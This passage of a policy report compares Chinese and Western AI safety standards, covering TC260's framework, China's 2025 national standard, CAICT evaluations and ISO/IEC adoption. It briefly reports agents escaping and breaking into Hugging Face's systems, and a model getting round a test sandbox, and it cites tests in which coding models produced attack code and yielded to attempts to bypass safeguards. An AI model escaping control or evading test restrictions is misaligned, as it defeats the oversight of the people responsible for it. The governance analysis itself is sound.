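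Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the main audience is domestic. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a different AI initiative. Version 1.0 had also quickly led to work on Chinese technical standards. They therefore read the Framework as a guide for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and think it also lets China lead by example abroad.

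Version 3.0 mostly fits this reading. TC260 again timed the release for Cybersecurity Week, and much of the new material is practical advice on agents. The text also still has a diplomatic purpose, since TC260 calls for a global governance framework and wants the World AI Cooperation Organization to play a leading part in building it. But the amount of technical detail is hard to explain if foreign governments were the only intended readers.

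Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the NIST AI RMF because both are guidance that could shape later standards or regulation. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster. If they are right, the Framework's non-binding status matters less as an objection to convergence, because its recommendations may later become requirements.

But they expect faster progress on some risks than on others. Control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and Sheehan and Singer think that order is unlikely to change. They read the new attention to weapons, open-weight models and loss of control as an attempt to prepare for large-scale risks that may emerge. They also judge that Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk. Version 3.0 supports this view, because in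 it TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" of AI governance.

Other evidence of official intentions is mixed. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's new working group on AI, used its first meeting to call for work on frontier risks and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. Mutual recognition would be a practical form of convergence. But AI Safety in China also reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that leaders hadn't made up their minds about it.

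Collections of encouraging statements can hide this uncertainty. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American research institute that focuses on extreme AI risks, gathers official Chinese statements in favour of international governance, including the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States both signed. The statements are real, but a collection of this kind naturally leaves out most of the discouraging signals.

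### A comparison of 44 documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes a more systematic comparison. It covers 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly from 2023 or later, including government policies, company white papers and technical reports on models. It leaves out international declarations to focus on what each side tells its domestic audience, which avoids much of the problem with diplomatic statements.

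The researchers read each document in its original language and marked passages on particular risks or ways of governing AI, using categories adapted from a CSET database. This produced 430 quotations. Two authors independently rated the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

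| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, lack of explainability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | External audits, licensing or registration, watermarking, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on data and computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

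The two sides agreed more about risks than about how to address them. The Framework and the EU Code show the same pattern. The strongest agreement was also on fairly uncontroversial subjects, such as the need for AI to be reliable.

Dangerous capabilities, the category that matters most for catastrophic risks, got only a moderate rating. Both sides recognized the danger but treated it differently. The test in American documents was whether AI made it easier to build a weapon than it would be with the internet alone, while CAICT's safety benchmark treated hazardous chemicals as prohibited content, alongside gambling and pornography. Siddiqui and colleagues also note that TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in the 2024 Basic Requirements, its standard for providers, but removed the reference from a later draft. It did so in the same year that it published a Framework covering the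 subject.

The weak rating for privacy may partly reflect how the researchers chose their documents. They acknowledge that their focus on AI policy could miss agreement in related laws, such as China's Personal Information Protection Law. The ratings also depend on judgement, and the team did not formally measure how consistently different people coded the same passage.

The comparison is also out of date. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, five months before the first version of the Framework, so they missed the best Chinese evidence for convergence. They also relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. An updated study would probably find more Chinese concern about catastrophic risks and fewer American federal rules to compare it with. Even then, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, official texts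 may not show how governments and companies apply them.

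## What the disagreement turns on: binding force, priorities and ISO/IEC work

The divergence view rests mainly on the 2025 national standard, while the convergence view rests mainly on the Framework. Choosing between them depends on whether the risks in the Framework become requirements, whether Chinese evaluators test for them, and whether ISO/IEC standards connect China's rules to other countries' rules. It also helps to know how closely the Western documents agree.

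### The clause that disappeared

China's requirements for providers once mentioned catastrophic risks. The 2024 Basic Requirements, in CSET's translation, said providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. They had to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy or modify itself, and focus on dangers such as the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But TC260 attached no test or pass mark to this clause, so it's unclear what a provider had to do to comply.

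The clause is missing from the 2025 national standard because TC260 removed the chapter of general provisions that contained it. The chapter's point about filing reappears in the new introduction, but nothing replaces the warning about long-term risks. In CSET's translation, the main text, the list of 31 risks and the test methods never mention biological or chemical weapons, or models that deceive people or copy themselves.

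An assessor could still fail a chatbot's explanation of how to grow a dangerous pathogen under broader entries, such as promoting terrorism, endangering health or breaking another law. However, the standard includes no instruction to ask the chatbot about pathogens.

One plausible explanation for the deletion is a change in drafting style. The 2025 text gives its requirements an evaluation method, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance, and an instruction to "pay close attention" is hard to test that way. If this is the reason, the deletion is weak evidence of how seriously TC260 takes the danger, especially since the committee had already included similar risks in the Framework.

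### What TC260 has drafted since

TC260 has produced a lot of other material since January 2025, but little of it deals directly with catastrophic risks.

| Document | Status | Treatment of catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Standards plan, January 2025 | Draft plan | Proposes future standards on loss of control |
| Labelling standard, 2025 | Mandatory, in force | None |
| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | Practice guide | Not addressed explicitly |
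| Report on AI agents, spring 2026 | Research report | Some limits on autonomy and ways to intervene |
| Classification and grading standard, July 2026 | Draft | Takes autonomy and severity into account |

The January 2025 plan was TC260's attempt to turn version 1.0 of the Framework into standards. SESEC (2025) counted 16 documents that TC260 had already published and eight in development. AI Safety in China (2025) reported that the plan covered 24 current and future standards, including some on misuse for cyberattacks, and that TC260 also intended to write standards on loss of control, agents and guardrails (controls that block unsafe behaviour). SESEC's two counts already add up to 24, so TC260 had probably not started the standards on loss of control. The plan proposed a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone was writing it.

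TC260 can quickly turn a shared risk into a binding rule, as it did with the labelling standard, GB 45438-2025. Since September 2025, the standard has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content. The EU's AI Act also requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. The two converge here on misleading content, which is far from a catastrophic risk.

TC260's emergency response guidelines explain how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. They could be useful in a catastrophe, but AI Safety in China notes that they don't explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models.

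In April 2026, TC260 named six priorities for the year: grading AI applications by risk, assessing the maturity of organisations' security, human-like services, agents, guardrails, and data protection. In May, its AI working group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 350 people, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). None of the six priorities mentions weapons or loss of control. If any of the 16 proposals deals with catastrophic risks, it is most likely one on agents or guardrails.

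TC260's work on AI agents is the most promising for convergence. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a 90-page TC260 report that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Most of the threats are everyday operational problems, such as data leaks or unauthorized tool use. But TC260 also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would matter if a more capable agent resisted control.

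The July 2026 draft on classifying and grading AI applications takes a broader approach. According to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), developers and operators would classify an application by where it is used, what it does, and how capable and autonomous it is. They would then grade it on a five-level scale, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", by the likelihood and severity of harm. The highest applicable level determines the overall grade.

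That last rule improves on the qualified rate, under which thousands of harmless answers can offset serious failures. Under the draft, an AI laboratory assistant with four minor risks and one major risk would be graded as major. The draft's weakness is that it grades applications, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before there was an application to grade.

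The CAC has also acted outside the standards system. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 it issued joint guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes plans for further standards that would cover AI systems from development onwards and address the possibility of AI escaping human control. It gives no timetable.

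For now, the evidence on binding force favours the divergence view. Sheehan and Singer expected Chinese guidance to quickly become binding rules, and on labelling it did. But two years after the first version of the Framework, TC260 has no finished standard that requires providers to test for weapons knowledge or loss of control. The planned mandatory standard on agents is the most likely to change this.

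### What Chinese evaluators prioritise

Requirements matter especially in China because companies seem to do little safety work beyond them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. If so, a risk that regulators don't ask about may get little attention, even if it features prominently in the Framework.

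The clearest evidence on official priorities comes from CAICT, the state research institute where Hu Naying works. In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. It gave "medium-low" priority to loss of control to a highly advanced AI, which it considered extremely severe but unlikely in the near term.

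CAICT still called for long-term monitoring of loss of control and technical preparation for it, but its method gives lower priority to any danger that hasn't appeared yet, even one that could be irreversible. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice, by contrast, must always assess loss of control. Both sides can call the risk severe and still disagree about whether a company should spend money on it today.

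CAICT found that Chinese and foreign evaluators used similar methods, but foreign tests tended to emphasise advanced risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focused more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. This supports the divergence view, and CAICT has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

Cyberattacks are an exception. The same report included tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attempts to get round their safeguards. CAICT rated two of the models high-risk and nine medium-risk. These are serious tests of a danger that Western evaluators also study, but the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

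Priorities began to shift in 2026. In February, CAICT released version 2.0 of its safety benchmark, which added deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. But AI Safety in China points out that the tests announced for the first half of the year included only some of the new categories. CAICT's first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices.

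Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that another state institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, was recruiting partners in July to build a benchmark covering 31 risks in five categories. TC260's list also has 31 risks in five categories, and the centre helped draft the 2025 national standard, so the benchmark probably follows that list. The centre started with a more traditional approach. The benchmark's six dimensions include content safety, value alignment and privacy, but none is specifically about weapons or loss of control.

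The political messages have changed faster than the tests. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to the Straits Times. In version 3.0 of the Framework, published in September, TC260 calls out-of-control agents a "prominent" risk and proposes work towards shared norms for catastrophic risks.

This doesn't necessarily reverse CAICT's ranking, which concerned a hypothetical future AI, whereas TC260 was writing about agents that already exist. Recent incidents would also raise the priority under CAICT's own method, because they make the risk look more likely. The Straits Times mentions two from the summer of 2026. In one, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. In the other, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

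Independent testing in China has gone further than the state benchmarks. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors the risks of advanced models. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated, according to headlines in AI Safety in China. An August update reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. This shows that China has the expertise to test for these risks, but a service's launch doesn't depend on Concordia's results.

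Western evaluators pay more attention to these dangers but often lack legal power. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says Britain lacks statutory powers to access models, mandatory incident reporting and the power to stop a dangerous system. China's regulator, by contrast, can test a public chatbot before launch, but the national standard used for filing doesn't direct anyone to test for loss of control.

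The evidence on priorities from 2025 suggests divergence, while that from 2026 shows some movement towards convergence. Published results from CAICT on deception and loss of control would be much stronger evidence of convergence than another speech.

### What ISO/IEC standards connect

In November 2024, China published GB/T 45081-2024, an identical adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international AI standard. A Chinese company that sets up an AI management system under the Chinese standard therefore follows the same requirements as a German company using the international text.

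TC28, not TC260, was responsible for the adoption. TC28 is China's national committee for information technology standards, and its AI subcommittee is the domestic counterpart of SC 42. The China Electronics Standardization Institute runs the secretariats of both TC28 and TC260, so the two can coordinate easily. But the adoption shows only that China accepts an international standard for managing AI, and gives little indication of whether TC260 wants to align its own safety requirements with foreign ones.

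The 2025 national standard cites no ISO/IEC documents. Its only normative reference, meaning a document whose provisions form part of the standard, is a Chinese glossary of information security terms. The bibliography has five entries: a Chinese glossary of AI terms, two Chinese standards on training data and data annotation, TC260's earlier guidelines on labelling, and the Interim Measures. Some ideas could have come from abroad without a citation, but a reader can't trace any of the requirements to an international text.

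Countries can share a management standard and still have very different content rules, because ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most of the specifics to the organization using it. If companies in Shanghai and Munich both sought certification for a chatbot, each would have to identify the laws and expectations that apply to it, assess its risks and possible effects on people, choose controls, assign responsibility, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

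The Shanghai company would include TC260's 31 risks among its obligations and might appoint someone to update its list of banned keywords, while the Munich company would include the AI Act and might appoint someone to handle discrimination complaints. Both could pass their audits even if the Shanghai chatbot refused to discuss a protest that the Munich chatbot described in detail.

The common standard still saves some work, because a company active in both countries can reuse its policies, staff roles, training records and incident procedures. But the certificate can't replace TC260's question tests, which assess the chatbot's answers.

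China also helps write the international standards. SC 42 has an American secretariat, but it held its first plenary meeting in Beijing in 2018, and its first chair worked for Huawei at the time. Chinese experts led work on ISO/IEC 5392, a standard on systems that organise knowledge for use by AI. China's role is substantial, but each participating country has one vote, so China can't set the committee's direction alone.

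Chinese officials want a larger role in setting international AI standards. A 2024 government plan aimed to help write more than 20 of them by 2026. In version 3.0 of the Framework, TC260 calls for closer coordination of countries' technical standards and governance rules. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, describes Beijing as wanting "an equal seat" where AI standards are set. China could adopt more foreign standards or persuade other countries to accept Chinese ones. Either would bring the texts closer together, though the second might worry Western governments if the proposals included China's approach to content.

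The ISO/IEC evidence supports the claim that Chinese and Western standards are converging on how companies organise their AI work. It gives little support to the larger claim that Chinese and Western regulators are starting to require the same behaviour from models.

### How closely Western standards agree

Dhiman's 2026 comparison covers ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF and the EU AI Act. Adding China's 2025 national standard to that comparison shows which differences are unique to China.

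| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF | EU AI Act | 2025 national standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | An organisation's management of AI | Risks from AI systems | AI systems and general-purpose models | Public generative AI services |
| Who decides what is unacceptable | The organisation, a contract or the law | Mostly the organisation | Legislators | TC260, following Chinese law |
| Numerical pass marks for outputs | None | None | None | At least 90% of sampled outputs |
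| Who checks | An auditor, if the company seeks certification | Nobody by default | Providers, authorities and sometimes outside assessors | Providers, then the regulator at filing |

In some respects China is closer to the EU than the United States is. Under both the AI Act and China's filing system, public authorities decide which risks matter, and some providers must show that they have dealt with those risks. American companies don't have to follow the NIST AI RMF. Legal force alone is therefore a poor reason to treat China as the outlier.

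Definitions of risk don't divide neatly between China and the West either. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and TC260's July 2026 draft grades applications in almost the same way. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk much more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. NIST combines probability with consequences, which can also be positive.

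China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard, but the EU doesn't treat it as sufficient for the AI Act. European standards bodies wrote a separate quality management standard for the Act, which focuses on harm to people's health, safety and rights.

The Western documents also differ on catastrophic risks. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must assess them, while NIST's Generative AI Profile lists weapons among its risks but doesn't require anyone to test for them. The Chinese standard differs greatly from the EU Code, but in practice it differs less from NIST's voluntary profile than their risk lists suggest.

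Two differences remain. One is the numerical pass mark, which is mainly a difference in method. A Western regulator could adopt one for medical advice, for example, without copying Chinese politics. The other is the aim of protecting the political system from criticism, which is a difference in purpose. None of the three other documents has a comparable aim.
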